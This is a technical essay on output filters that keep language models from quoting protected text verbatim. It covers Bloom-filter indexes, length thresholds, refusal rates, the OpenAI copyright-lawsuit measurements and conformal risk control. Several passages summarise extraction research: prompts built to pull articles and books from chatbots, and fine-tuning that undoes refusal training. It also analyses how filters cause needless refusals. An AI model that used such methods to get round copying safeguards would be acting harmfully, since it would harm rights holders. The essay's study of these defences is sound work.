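### Why index errors cause refusals and not leaks

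A Bloom filter's only errors are false alarms, which can lengthen a span or create a new one but can't shorten one. An index error can therefore block a good answer but can't let a forbidden quote through.

The effect of a false alarm depends on what the index is for. *Bloom Filters in Adversarial Environments* (Naor and Yogev, 2014) gives the example of a spam filter that stores approved email addresses in a Bloom filter, where a false alarm lets spam through.

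An operator could introduce the same weakness into a copying filter by adding a second Bloom filter for text that anyone may quote, such as statutes, and ignoring every hit that also matches it. A false alarm in the second filter would make the system ignore a real hit in the first. Losing any one of 13 windows in the 63-character ferry quote would split it into two spans shorter than 50 characters. At one false alarm per 1,000 lookups, the system would miss about 1.3 percent of such quotes. An exact index of the exempt texts would avoid this.

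False alarms alone almost never cause a refusal, because 26 would have to occur in a row. Repetitive text is an exception. A row of 50 identical letters contains the same window 26 times, so a single false alarm, which has a chance of about one in 1,000, is enough to cause a refusal.

Real matches between unrelated texts are a much more common cause of needless refusals. Marone and Van Durme found that 7.5 percent of 25-character strings in the Pile were repeats, as were 1.6 percent of 50-character strings, each of which contains 26 consecutive 25-character matches. The matches cluster because neighbouring windows share 24 of their 25 characters. If they were independent, 26 in a row would have a probability of about 10^−29. Some of this repetition comes from duplicated documents, but new writing matches old text too. In New York Times articles published after the Pile, Marone and Van Durme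 found a 50-character match that was just the name of the National Counterintelligence and Security Center with its punctuation.

A filter like BloomScrub also joins shorter matches from different works, as in the New York Stock Exchange example. This is far more likely than a chain of false alarms because it requires only two ordinary phrases that overlap in a long name.

### Hostile queries to the index

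The usual false-alarm rate rests on the assumption that nobody chooses queries to cause errors. Naor and Yogev studied an attacker who does. In their model, the attacker chooses the stored strings, submits queries one at a time and learns each result, then must name a new string that the filter will wrongly report as stored. The filter is resilient if the attacker succeeds no more often than the stated false-alarm rate.

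They proved that compact filters can resist every efficient attacker of this kind if and only if one-way functions exist. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography assumes they exist. An ordinary Bloom filter has no such protection. *A Model for Learned Bloom Filters, and Optimizing by Sandwiching* (2019) points out that anyone with the hash functions or the finished filter can find false alarms.

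None of this weakens the certificate, because Naor and Yogev's definition requires the filter to report every stored string with probability 1, and a standard Bloom filter does so whatever queries it receives. An attacker can search only for false alarms, which cause refusals. These are hard to use because, of the about 10^78 strings of 50 characters that 37 possible characters allow, only a handful should consist entirely of false alarms. Anyone who wants a refusal can get one more easily by asking the model to repeat a passage from a listed work.

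A more practical concern is who can add texts to the protected list. If anyone can, someone could submit a document full of common phrases and make the system refuse ordinary answers. The certificate would still hold, but the system would be much less useful.

Some newer filters correct false alarms as they find them. *Support Optimality and Adaptive Cuckoo Filters* (Kopelowitz, 2021) presents one such design and proves that an attacker who learns from each result can still force many false alarms in a broad family of these filters. In a copying filter, a faulty correction would be worse than a false alarm, because it could erase a protected string and allow a leak. Naor and Yogev's definition for filters that change with use rules this out by requiring every stored string to remain a hit after any sequence of queries.

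Their own remedy is to scramble every string with a secret key before storing it or looking it up. The filter's logic stays the same, and it still misses nothing because a stored string and a matching query scramble to the same result. The key is the only extra data to store, and lookups stay fast because most modern processors have built-in instructions for the encryption. The protection holds even if an attacker obtains the whole index, as long as the key stays secret.

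The main benefit of a key in a copying filter is probably that it keeps the protected texts private. Someone who stole the index but not the key could no longer rebuild an article by testing guesses. However, the company running the filter needs the key, so a publisher that supplies an index of its archive would still have to trust that company. A key also wouldn't stop a user from testing guesses through the chatbot, because the software scrambles those queries with the same key.

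## How is the length threshold chosen, and what does a strict one cost?

Neither the proof nor copyright law determines which threshold an operator should choose. A lower threshold catches shorter quotes, but it also sends more answers for rewriting and leads to more refusals. Zhang and colleagues call their limits of 50 and 100 characters strict and note that GitHub's coding assistant Copilot reportedly blocks matches longer than 150 characters. Their experiments measure many of the drawbacks of such limits, but not the share of answers that the system refuses.

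### The BloomScrub experiments

Zhang and colleagues ran the same test on their 28,000 New York Times articles and on 10,000 articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. For each collection, they trained a copy of the rewriting model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, on the articles for three full passes and used it as the drafting model. It continued each article from its first 200 tokens, and the threshold was 50 characters.

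They compared BloomScrub with three other defences. One was a system prompt, a standing instruction telling the model that it doesn't provide news articles, song lyrics or poems. Another was MemFree, set to block runs of six tokens. The last was R-CAD (reversed context-aware decoding), which retrieves a protected article and runs the model both with and without it. R-CAD then scores each possible next token as

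2 × (score without the article) − (score with the article),

which makes the article's own wording less likely.

In each cell of the table, the first figure is for the Times and the second is for CNN and the Daily Mail. The BloomScrub figures are for the method without its refusal step.

| Method | Answers with a quote over 50 characters | Answers with a quote over 100 | Longest match with the real continuation, in characters | Relevance, 1 to 5 | Score on fact questions |
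|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 62.5% / 58.3% | 20.0% / 22.7% | 542 / 314 | 3.0 / 3.5 | 47.9% / 27.7% |
| System prompt | 63.7% / 57.2% | 20.0% / 19.1% | 542 / 575 | 2.9 / 3.3 | 44.2% / 27.4% |
| MemFree | 33.4% / 24.1% | 0.7% / 2.9% | 73 / 164 | 2.8 / 3.4 | 45.0% / 25.8% |
| R-CAD | 55.0% / 43.6% | 13.2% / 13.0% | 291 / 218 | 2.6 / 2.7 | 47.9% / 27.7% |
| BloomScrub | 10.9% / 5.6% | 0.0% / 0.1% | 54 / 50 | 2.9 / 3.3 | 47.8% / 27.7% |

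The system prompt made almost no difference. R-CAD reduced long quotes only moderately, and sometimes ran words together or produced nonsense words. It did better on the average similarity measure, beating BloomScrub on the CNN and Daily Mail articles. BloomScrub was clearly the best at removing long quotes, the task it was built for.

Most of the quotes that BloomScrub failed to remove came from outside the passage the model was supposed to continue. No answer matched its own continuation for more than 54 characters on the Times articles, or 50 on the others, so the longer surviving quotes must match other articles or other parts of the same one. This suggests that many of them are names and stock phrases that news stories share.

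The last column is a weak measure of how much the filter harms output quality. For the Times, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o write questions with answers of two or three words, such as a date or a company name. An answer that short can hardly contain a 50-character quote, so the filter would rarely affect it. The relevance scores that another language model gave the continuations are a better measure, and they fell by 0.1 and 0.2 points.

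### How many answers the system refuses

The next table compares BloomScrub with and without its refusal step. A higher accuracy score means the judging model found fewer invented details.

| Articles | Refusal step | Quote over 50 characters | Quote over 100 | Longest match with the real continuation | Relevance | Faithfulness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | off | 10.9% | 0.0% | 54 | 2.9 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
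| New York Times | on | 0.0% | 0.0% | 41 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| CNN and Daily Mail | off | 5.6% | 0.1% | 50 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| CNN and Daily Mail | on | 0.0% | 0.0% | 42 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 2.6 |

Accuracy rose because a refusal contains no false statements.

Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the system refused, but their figures imply a minimum. With the refusal step off, the system gives an answer with a quote over 50 characters only after it has used up its permitted rewrites, which is when the refusal step would apply. So with that step on, it must have refused at least 10.9 percent of the Times prompts and 5.6 percent of the others. The rates are probably higher, because it also refuses when a quote is exactly 50 characters long or when the index has joined fragments from different articles.

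The fall in relevance gives a rough estimate of how often the system refused. Suppose the judging model gave every refusal a 1, the lowest score, and the refused answers would otherwise have averaged 2.9. Each refusal then lowered the score by an average of 1.9 points, so a fall of 0.3 points on the Times articles means that the system refused about 16 percent of the time (0.3 / 1.9). Because the published scores are rounded, the rate could be anywhere from 11 to 21 percent. The same calculation for CNN and the Daily Mail gives about 9 percent, with a range of 4 to 13.

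Ordinary users of a filter with the same list should see far fewer refusals, because this test took its prompts from articles the model had just been trained on. But Zhang and colleagues didn't measure refusals on everyday requests. *CopyShield* (Alshehyari, 2026) reports a false-alarm rate for a different defence, a classifier that reads a model's internal activations and interrupts the model when copying seems likely. The classifier cut near-verbatim copying by 89 percent but raised false alarms on 6 percent of factual questions.

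### Why a lower threshold means more rewriting

Lowering the threshold from 100 to 50 characters raises the share of drafts about Times articles that need rewriting from about 20 percent to over 60 percent.

Each rewrite also has to change more. To break a quote of L characters into pieces shorter than τ, a model must change at least

⌊L / τ⌋ characters,

that is, L divided by τ and rounded down. The longest quote in the Times test, at 542 characters, needs at least two changes for a threshold of 250, five for 100 and ten for 50. A rewriting model usually changes far more than the minimum, but it can still miss a stretch. If it leaves 60 characters intact, the answer passes at 100 and goes back for another rewrite at 50.

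When Zhang and colleagues lowered the threshold on the Times articles, the average number of rewrites rose steadily, but even at 50 it was no more than about two per answer. Two rewrites by a model as large as the one that wrote the draft would roughly triple both the computation and the wait.

Before enforcing any limit, an operator can estimate what share of drafts each threshold would send for rewriting by recording the longest quote in each draft during a trial run. The trial run doesn't show how many of those drafts would end in refusal, which depends on how well the rewriting works.

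### Names and phrases that can't be reworded

Some long matches have no good paraphrase. Zhang and colleagues' main example is "the Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints", which is 62 characters long. With a threshold of 50, the system can never release an answer that gives the name in full if a listed article contains it. It can release an answer that uses the abbreviation FLDS, if the rewriting model produces one.

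Other surviving quotes included the names of two American health agencies in a row, a Mayo Clinic doctor's name and job title, and three consecutive folk-song titles. Few authors would object to any of these. But another was a complete question from a news story about whether healthy people should wear masks outdoors. A model could easily have reworded it, but the rewriting failed.

Zhang and colleagues counted the surviving quotes that contained a name of 30 characters or more to find out how many were unavoidable. Such names appeared in 27.2 percent of the surviving quotes for the Times and 43.3 percent for CNN and the Daily Mail, compared with 12.0 and 10.5 percent of quotes without protection. They conclude that BloomScrub had rewritten most of the quotes it could. The figures support this only partly, since more than half of the surviving quotes in each collection contained no such name.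 Some of those were lists of shorter names, but others were ordinary prose.

Zhang and colleagues also count it as an advantage that the rewriting model can keep a name that has no good substitute. This works only while the refusal step is off. With it on, keeping the name causes a refusal, so a user can't have both the certificate and the full name of the church. In their preprint, they call overprotection minor in practice because the filter caused so little loss of utility, but the evidence for this comes from the version that can't refuse.

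### Ordinary writing and the whole web

A longer protected list contains more innocent phrases. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Aerni, Rando and colleagues, 2024) gave chat models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google everyday tasks, such as writing a tutorial or a travel blog post, and searched for their answers in 10 terabytes of web text. On average, 8 to 15 percent of the models' text was in runs of at least 50 characters that also appeared online. For encyclopedia articles, the figure was over 27 percent.

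Human writing matches the web less often. Aerni and colleagues checked short stories, explanations and film reviews that people had posted after the models' training data ended. In all three groups, the median text had no 50-character match. Film reviews matched for over 7 percent of their length on average, largely because of plagiarism. Of the 135 reviews that matched the web for at least 80 percent of their length, 122 were copies of other reviews.

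A 50-character match can be someone's distinctive prose or just a common expression. One model wrote "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse", a stock phrase that is exactly 50 characters long. When models wrote news articles about real events, the overlap was almost twice as high for events before the end of their training data as for later ones. Memorised reports therefore explain part of the overlap, but much of it appears even when the model can't have seen any report of the event.

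More recent measurements are consistent with this. *ParaPO* (2025) measured the 11-word overlap between training data and the creative writing of two versions of the open model Tulu 3 8B. The ratios, apparently percentages, were 16.8 and 8.7. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* compared the output of three open models with their full training data. When the prompt was an ordinary sentence, the longest match in an answer averaged 13 to 18 tokens, or roughly 55 to 80 characters. Only 0.4 to 0.9 percent of these answers had a match of 50 tokens or more.

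A 50-character limit would therefore stop a great deal of ordinary text if the protected list were the whole web. About half of the short stories in Aerni and colleagues' study contained a match of that length, and factual writing had more. Rewriting wouldn't solve the problem, because the new wording also comes from a language model and may match something else. If a share f of all texts fail, and the draft and its five rewrites are independent attempts, the system refuses

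f^6

of all requests. That is 1.6 percent if half of texts fail, and 53 percent if nine in ten do. The real rate could be higher, because some phrases survive every rewrite. For the Times articles, where 62.5 percent of drafts failed, the formula predicts 6 percent, but the system refused at least 10.9 percent.

A 100-character limit is much easier to apply to the whole web, since only about 2.5 percent of the answers in Aerni and colleagues' study had a match that long. When the filter checks only a short list of texts, even a strict limit has little effect on ordinary writing. *StoryScope* (2026) compared stories by three recent models with the one human story each was based on. Only 0.43 to 0.63 percent of the models' stories shared a run of 13 words (about 70 characters) with that human story, beyond what unrelated stories shared.

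A web-sized list also causes a problem for BloomScrub's 25-character windows. Almost every answer that Aerni and colleagues tested matched the web somewhere for 30 characters. With so many short hits, the filter would often join fragments from unrelated pages into long quotes that exist nowhere. An operator could prevent this by making the windows as long as the threshold, so that a single hit is a forbidden quote, but then a single false alarm would also block an answer. At one false alarm per 1,000 lookups, about 61 percent of 1,000-character answers would have at least one. Reducing the rate to one in a million would lower that to about 0.1 percent but double the index, to as much as 36 terabytes for the web text in this study.

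### One limit or several

A single limit protects short works less than long ones. A haiku in English has perhaps 65 characters, so a limit of 100 would allow a model to recite all of it, but only one sentence of a novel. An operator could set a limit of 40 characters for poems and lyrics, 100 for news and 150 for novels.

Setting a separate limit for each class of work doesn't weaken the proof. Each class needs its own list, limit and Bloom filter, and the certificate guarantees that no answer contains a run from any class's list that reaches that class's limit. If a news article quotes a poem that is also on the poetry list, the poetry limit still applies to those lines.

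Zhang and colleagues suggest choosing the threshold according to context. But if software picks a limit for each answer, the certificate guarantees only the highest limit the software could pick. A system that chooses between 50 and 250 characters has a certified limit of 250, even if it rarely goes that high.

### Exceptions to the limit

The simplest exception for names is a fixed list of phrases that don't count toward the threshold. The filter could treat each listed name as a gap between two quotes. With a threshold of 50, an answer could then include 49 characters of an article, the 61 characters of the church's name without its hyphen, and 49 more characters, for an unbroken quote of 159. A quote with several listed names could be even longer.

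A better rule is to keep the quote whole and subtract the names from its length. The longest quote the filter would allow around the church's name, including the name itself, is then 49 + 61 = 110 characters. The certificate guarantees that no quote contains τ or more characters outside the listed names. Software that recognises names automatically would remove the need to compile a list, but any sentence it misclassified as a name would not count towards the limit.

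Titles need the same treatment. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) compared research papers written by GPT models with the real papers whose titles and abstracts the models had seen. The longest runs of text that the generated and real papers shared were entries in standard reference lists, which a model can't paraphrase without making them wrong.

Exempting any phrase that appears in many different documents would cover names and stock phrases automatically, but it would also exempt the passages that models are most likely to recite. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, the openings of long matches typically occurred many times in the training data, with medians between 10 and 149 in the largest English collection for the two smaller models. A famous page of a novel that thousands of websites have copied would be exempt.

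Exempting quotations would be worse, because a user could ask for a whole chapter in quotation marks and the certificate would guarantee nothing. Requiring attribution for the exemption wouldn't be reliable either, since Aerni and colleagues found that models sometimes credited quotations to the wrong source or to none.

Public-domain text is a safer exception if the operator keeps an exact index of it. The certificate then guarantees that any run of τ characters the output copies from the protected list also occurs in the public-domain collection. This would allow Bible verses, which were among the long matches that everyday prompts produced. The collection must contain only public-domain text, because a pirated novel in it would lose all protection. A modern translation of an old book may still be under copyright.

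Leaving licensed works off the protected list is safer than adding them to the exempt collection. Suppose a newspaper licenses its archive, which includes a review quoting 300 characters of a novel. If the operator exempts the archive, the filter will release those 300 characters, although the newspaper had no right to license them. If the operator only leaves the archive off the protected list, the filter will still block them because the novel is on the list. Either way, the certificate no longer covers the newspaper's own articles.

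Exempting text that users paste in would let them edit or translate their own documents without triggering the filter. The certificate would then cover every run of τ characters from the protected list except those the user had supplied in full.

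## How does a certified limit differ from a low measured rate?

A certified limit on what a system can release applies to every prompt. A measured rate is an average over the prompts that testers tried or users sent, so it can be tiny even if the system fails on one prompt every time.

For each prompt x, let w(x) be its share of all prompts and f(x) the probability that the released answer contains a forbidden quote. A test on ordinary use estimates the average

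Σ w(x) × f(x),

while a certificate guarantees that f(x) = 0 for every x. Suppose one prompt in 100 million asks for the ferry article in a form that always succeeds, and no other prompt ever fails. The average rate is then one in 100 million, and a test of ten million prompts has about a 90 percent chance of finding nothing. But anyone who knows the working prompt can get the article every time. If that person posts the prompt online, w(x) rises and the failure rate rises with it, although nobody has changed the model.

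Measurement has its own advantage because testers can look for any kind of copying. They can count passages with a few altered words, or passages from works that nobody put on the protected list, neither of which a certificate covers.

### What a clean test can rule out

Finding no failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance that N tests all come back clean is

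(1 − p)^N.

This chance is 5 percent when p is about 3/N, because e^−3 is about 0.05. Statisticians call this the rule of three: after N clean tests, 3/N is an upper limit on the failure rate with 95 percent confidence. A thousand clean answers therefore limit the rate only to 0.3 percent. A system that failed that often would still pass the test about one time in twenty, and at a million answers a day, it would give about 3,000 that contain a forbidden quote. Showing that the rate is below one in a billion would take three billion clean answers.

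The New York Times and other news publishers are suing OpenAI over its use of their articles. OpenAI's *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities*, a brief filed in September 2026, reports that the company's expert prompted its models about 710 randomly chosen articles and found no copied passages in more than 68,000 outputs. By the rule of three, the copying rate for prompts of that kind could still be as high as 44 per million outputs.

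Even that limit is probably too low, because the 68,000 outputs weren't independent tests. There were about 96 for each article, and if a model hasn't memorised an article, all 96 are likely to be clean. Treating each article as a single test is safer. With 710 clean articles, such prompts could still extract up to 0.42 percent of all the articles. The publishers are suing over more than 10.8 million articles, according to PPC Land, so 0.42 percent would be about 46,000 of them.

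### 24 quotes in 20 million conversations

OpenAI relies most on a figure from real use. Its expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations and found 24 instances of verbatim copying from the publishers' articles. The company reported this in September and repeated it in October when opposing the publishers' own request for a ruling without a trial.

That is 1.2 instances per million conversations. Counts of rare, independent events vary by chance, and a count of 24 is compatible with a true average of roughly 15 to 36, so the rate could be anywhere from 0.8 to 1.8 per million. OpenAI says that more than a billion people use its models. If each of them had one conversation like those in the sample, a rate of 1.2 per million would produce about 1,200 instances.

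The rate per answer is lower, because most conversations contain several answers. In a companion brief on the authors' lawsuits, OpenAI (2026) described a search of 95 million outputs from the same conversations. If the search for news articles covered the same outputs, it found about one instance per four million answers. The search for books found 14 instances, including near-verbatim ones.

These counts cover only the works in the lawsuits. A newspaper or novelist who hasn't sued can't use them to tell how often ChatGPT copies their work, and the total for all protected works must be higher.

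The counts also can't show how often ChatGPT would break a 50-character limit, because OpenAI's summary doesn't give the minimum length of an instance. The longest news quotes it mentions were 29 and 43 words, roughly 170 and 260 characters. A 50-character match is only eight or nine words, and Aerni and colleagues found that such matches with web text are common in ordinary chatbot answers. A filter with a 50-character limit and the publishers' articles on its list would probably act far more often than once per million conversations.

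The figure comes from one side's argument in a lawsuit. By OpenAI's account, the publishers' own experts found similar or lower rates, the highest being 1.1 per million for the Times and the Daily News group. The publishers object mainly to the sample. In a July motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample at all. They say that OpenAI deleted or replaced about 10 percent of the conversations selected for it, and that the rest include too few in which ChatGPT retrieved web pages. They also say that redactions, including of the publishers' names, made the sample harder to search.

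The missing 10 percent alone probably wouldn't change the figure much. To double the count, those two million conversations would have to contain another 24 instances, about ten times the rate in the rest of the sample. That could happen if the missing conversations were unusual, for example because people trying to extract an article may be more likely to delete the conversation afterwards.

The shortage of conversations that use web retrieval is a more serious problem. A chatbot that has just opened an article can copy from it even if the model never memorised it. If the sample contains too few of these conversations, it understates this kind of copying, and a larger sample selected the same way would too. Redactions could also hide copying, since removing a name from the middle of a quote splits the match in two. How much this matters depends on whether the experts searched the redacted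 text.

According to MediaPost, the publishers also say that OpenAI added "blocks and filters" aimed at their works after they sued. If so, later conversations may contain less copying from the Times than from a newspaper that didn't sue.

Unlike a certificate, the measurements describe particular models. The lawsuits concern GPT-3 to GPT-4o mini, and a newer model could copy more or less. This is true whatever the court decides. The court had not settled the wider dispute by 11 November, when Hendrix (2026) wrote in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* that the judge would take up the fair-use question soon.

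### Users who try to extract text

A low rate of copying in ordinary conversations doesn't show how often users who try to extract text would succeed, because hardly anyone in the sample was trying. OpenAI (2024) called deliberate extraction a misuse that breaks its terms of use. Those terms may matter in a dispute with the user, but they don't limit what the system releases.

Experts on both sides tested deliberate extraction separately, and OpenAI summarised the results in its briefs:

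- OpenAI's expert sent more than 9,400 prompts designed to extract 19 articles. On average, ChatGPT reproduced 2.3 percent of the text.
- The publishers' experts used more than 250 million prompts, along with unreleased models and settings that ChatGPT users can't change. They recovered parts of fewer than 2.6 percent of the articles. The Times alone is suing over about six million articles, so at that rate the experts would have recovered parts of up to 157,000 of them.
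- The authors' expert used more than 5.3 million prompts. The longest unbroken passage he obtained was 1,899 words of *A Game of Thrones*.

OpenAI stresses that the last passage is only 0.62 percent of the book, but it is more than 10,000 characters long, over 200 times a 50-character limit. A low percentage doesn't limit the length of the longest quote, because a model can copy several pages of a long novel before reaching one percent of the book.

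Other commercial models have released far more. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered 95.8 percent of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* nearly word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 percent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 percent from Grok 3 and 4.0 percent from GPT-4.1. In most of their experiments with other books, they recovered 10 percent or less.

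Developers also train models to refuse requests for protected text, but later training can undo this. Fine-tuning is further training on a small set of examples. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) found that it led GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to reproduce up to 85 to 90 percent of copyrighted books that weren't among the examples.

Fine-tuning doesn't affect an output filter, because the filter compares strings regardless of how the model was trained. Liu and colleagues attribute some of Gemini's lower scores to output filters, which suggests that those filters still blocked text after fine-tuning. The operator must still run every answer from the fine-tuned model through the filter.

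### What companies disclose about their filters

Several companies already check outputs for copied text. An outsider can't tell whether any of these filters enforces a hard limit without knowing which texts it checks against, how long a match must be and what the filter does when it finds one. The table shows which of these details the companies describe publicly.

| Filter | What it checks against | Length that triggers it | What happens on a match |
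|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | public code on GitHub | about 150 characters | hides the suggestion, if the user or employer has chosen to block matches |
| Microsoft protected-material detection | known text such as song lyrics | not given | blocks or flags the text, possibly after the user has seen it |
| Google Gemini | not given | not given | stops the answer and gives "recitation" as the reason |
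| OpenAI | passages from its training data that its tests found prone to copying | not given | not given |

Copilot's filter comes closest to a limit that someone could state and prove. It compares the suggestion together with the code around it, so a match can include code that the user already wrote. But the description gives the figure as "about" 150 characters, and a certificate needs an exact number and an exact rule for normalisation. The filter also sets no limit if the user chooses to allow matches.

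Microsoft discloses more about how its filter delivers text than about how it matches text. Its asynchronous streaming mode can show text before the filter has checked it, so no limit can be certified in that mode. In the default mode, the filter checks text before the user receives it, but without a list of works or a match length there is no property to certify. Microsoft's Customer Copyright Commitment is closer to insurance than to a limit on copying, because it applies only after someone has made a claim, and it might not cover text flagged after the user has seen it.

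Google's filter abstains by stopping the answer, so developers see an answer that breaks off, or no answer. Without the list and the length, they can't tell which copying the filter would miss.

OpenAI gives the most technical detail about its index. It told the court that it built a Bloom filter as a "fail-safe" to screen outputs as the model generates them. It ran internal tests to find passages its models were prone to reproduce, and stored those passages in the index.

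The publishers link this filter to an internal OpenAI effort called Project Giraffe, though much of their account is blacked out in the public version of their motion. They allege that the work began in May 2022, before ChatGPT's release. They also allege that OpenAI estimated how likely its models were to reproduce passages from the Times and removed passages below a certain likelihood from its datasets. According to the publishers, OpenAI had collected 78 million conversations for related tests by June 2023, while telling the court that it had no practical way to search its logs. In February 2026, a judge ordered OpenAI to answer questions about the project (Moreno, 2026, *Judge Seeks Clarity On OpenAI's 'Project Giraffe' For IP Suit*).

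OpenAI's description shows that its filter can't certify a limit for whole books or articles. The index holds only the passages that OpenAI's tests flagged, so the filter can't detect passages that the tests missed, just as MemFree let through passages that were too rare for its index. OpenAI also can't anticipate every way of extracting text. If the company tested only its standard models, for example, it could have missed passages that a model reproduces only after fine-tuning.

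Measuring how much the filter reduces copying is also difficult. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March a judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million logs from before it introduced the filter. PPC Land reports that the experts on both sides alleged 68 instances of copying in 108 million conversations. The total suggests these were the 88 million older conversations and the 20 million in the disputed sample. The combined rate is about 0.6 per million, half the rate OpenAI's expert found in the sample alone.

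This is more likely to be because the two groups of conversations aren't comparable than because ChatGPT copied less before it had the filter. The older conversations include no web retrieval, according to the publishers, and the experts used several methods to search for copying.

OpenAI says it stored only some passages because it can't compare every output with the hundreds of billions or trillions of words in its training data. A Bloom filter's lookups don't get slower as the list grows, but the filter gets larger. At the false-alarm rate used earlier, indexing every 25-character window of a trillion words would take roughly 11 terabytes.

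A certificate for the publishers' articles would need a much smaller index. If the 10.8 million articles average 5,000 characters, an index of every window in them would take about 97 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a single large server.

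## Can a statistical guarantee replace a hard limit?

A complete index makes it possible to certify a limit on verbatim quotes, because software can measure a quote exactly. But people have to judge whether a story takes too much of a novel's plot or a generated picture looks too much like a particular photograph, and they don't always agree.

For copying of this kind, an operator can use conformal risk control, which sets a filter's strictness using examples that people have already judged. This method limits only the average rate at which the filter releases bad outputs, so some copies can still get through.

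### Setting the cut-off

The operator collects N outputs from the system and has people judge each one. Each output gets a loss between 0 and 1, such as the share of judges who call it a copy. Software then gives every output a risk score without using the judges' answers. A classifier could supply the score, or a measure of similarity to protected works. The system will release only outputs whose score is below some cut-off, and the operator picks the loosest cut-off that satisfies

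(total loss of the released calibration outputs + 1) / (N + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the target risk. A withheld output counts as zero loss. The added 1 treats the next output as if it were the worst possible.

For a target of 1 percent and 999 judged outputs, the released outputs may have a total loss of at most 9. With 99 judged outputs, the total loss must be zero. With fewer than 99, no cut-off satisfies the inequality, and the system has to withhold everything. Low targets therefore require people to judge many outputs. To certify a rate of 1.2 per million, the rate per conversation that OpenAI's expert measured for news articles, an operator would need more than 830,000 judged outputs.

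The guarantee requires the calibration outputs and the new output to be exchangeable, which means that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Cards dealt from a shuffled deck are exchangeable because every order is equally likely, but they aren't independent, since dealing one ace makes the next less likely.

If all N + 1 outputs are exchangeable, each is equally likely to be the new one. Suppose someone knew all N + 1 losses and chose the loosest cut-off that kept their average at or below α. The new output's expected loss would then also be at most α. The operator doesn't know the new output's loss, but the added 1 makes the operator's cut-off at least as strict as the one chosen with all the losses known. A stricter cut-off only withholds more, so it can't raise the loss.

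The guarantee limits copies as a share of all requests, including those the system declines. If the system withholds half its outputs, a risk of 1 percent per request can mean that 2 percent of the released outputs are copies. Operators usually want to limit the average loss among released outputs. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) uses the standard term "selective risk" for this average.

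Selective risk is harder to control because a looser cut-off can raise or lower it, depending on whether the extra outputs released are copies or originals. The rate in the calibration sample therefore goes up and down as the cut-off moves, and a rule that takes the loosest passing cut-off may pick one where the rate is low by chance. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact example in which an earlier method with this rule misses its target, even with independent samples. The paper's own method starts from a cut-off shown to be safe using separate data, and searches only a limited distance beyond it. Kotte tests cut-offs from the strictest to the loosest and stops at the first failure.

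### Averages, confidence and single outputs

Suppose 100 companies calibrate the same filter to a target of 1 percent, each with its own random sample of the same traffic. They could mean three different things by a guarantee:

- The risk is at most 1 percent on average over the samples they might have drawn. The inequality above gives this. A company with an unrepresentative sample may still choose too loose a cut-off and run at 2 percent for as long as it keeps it.
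- Each company has a probability of at least 1 − δ of choosing a cut-off whose true risk is at most 1 percent. If δ is 10 percent, about ten of the companies could still be over the target without knowing it.
- Each released output is free of copying. Neither kind of calibration gives this. A released output can be a complete copy.

A guarantee with probability 1 − δ needs a margin for bad luck in the sample. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) describes a method called COIN that provides the margin with an upper confidence bound, an estimate of the risk that is deliberately too high. The simplest of the three bounds that Kotte compares, Hoeffding's, requires

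observed risk + √(ln(2/δ) / 2k) ≤ α,

where k is the number of calibration outputs that pass the cut-off. With a target of 1 percent and δ at 10 percent, this takes about 15,000 outputs even if every one of them is clean. Bernstein's bound, which takes account of how much the losses vary, takes about 700.

Kotte's third method treats each output as a bet that the true risk is below α, starting with a stake of 1. A clean output increases the stake and a copy reduces it. If the true risk is α or more, the chance that the stake ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ, so reaching 1/δ shows with confidence 1 − δ that the risk is below α. At a target of 1 percent, each clean output multiplies the stake by at most 1.005, so it takes about 460 clean outputs to turn 1 into 10. That is far fewer than 15,000, but more than four times the 99 that suffice for the guarantee on average.

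Some guarantees combine a high-probability bound with an average. In Wang and colleagues' method, the probability 1 − δ applies to the data that establish the safe starting point, but the risk of the final cut-off is still an average over calibration samples. An operator comparing two products both advertised as "1 percent with 90 percent confidence" would have to check what the 90 percent refers to in each.

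### The minimum share to withhold

If the system's outputs are worse than the target to begin with, it has to withhold some of them, however good the method. Let μ be the average loss if the system released everything, M the largest loss an output can have, and p the share it releases. The released outputs contribute at most αp to μ, and the withheld ones at most M(1 − p):

μ ≤ αp + M(1 − p)

Solving for the withheld share gives

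1 − p ≥ (μ − α) / (M − α).

Zhang and colleagues' results for BloomScrub on New York Times articles show what this means in practice. After rewriting but before refusal, 10.9 percent of answers contained a quote over 50 characters. Here M is 1, because an answer either breaks the limit or doesn't. For a target of 1 percent, the system has to withhold at least

(0.109 − 0.01) / (1 − 0.01) = 0.10,

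or 10 percent of its answers. Of 1,000 answers, 109 are over the limit. A perfect filter would withhold 100 of those and release the other 900 answers, 9 of them with a forbidden quote.

A hard limit is the case α = 0 for every mixture of prompts. A loss can't be negative, so if the average loss among released answers is zero, none of them breaks the limit. The minimum refusal rate becomes μ/M, here 10.9 percent. Tolerating a 1 percent risk would therefore avoid at most 9 refusals per 1,000 answers, and each refusal avoided would release a forbidden quote. Where an exact test exists, so small a reduction in refusals doesn't justify releasing those quotes.

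Calibration alone can't reach α = 0, because the left side of its inequality is always at least 1/(N + 1). A filter can reach α = 0 only if its score is the exact quantity it has to limit, as with quote length.

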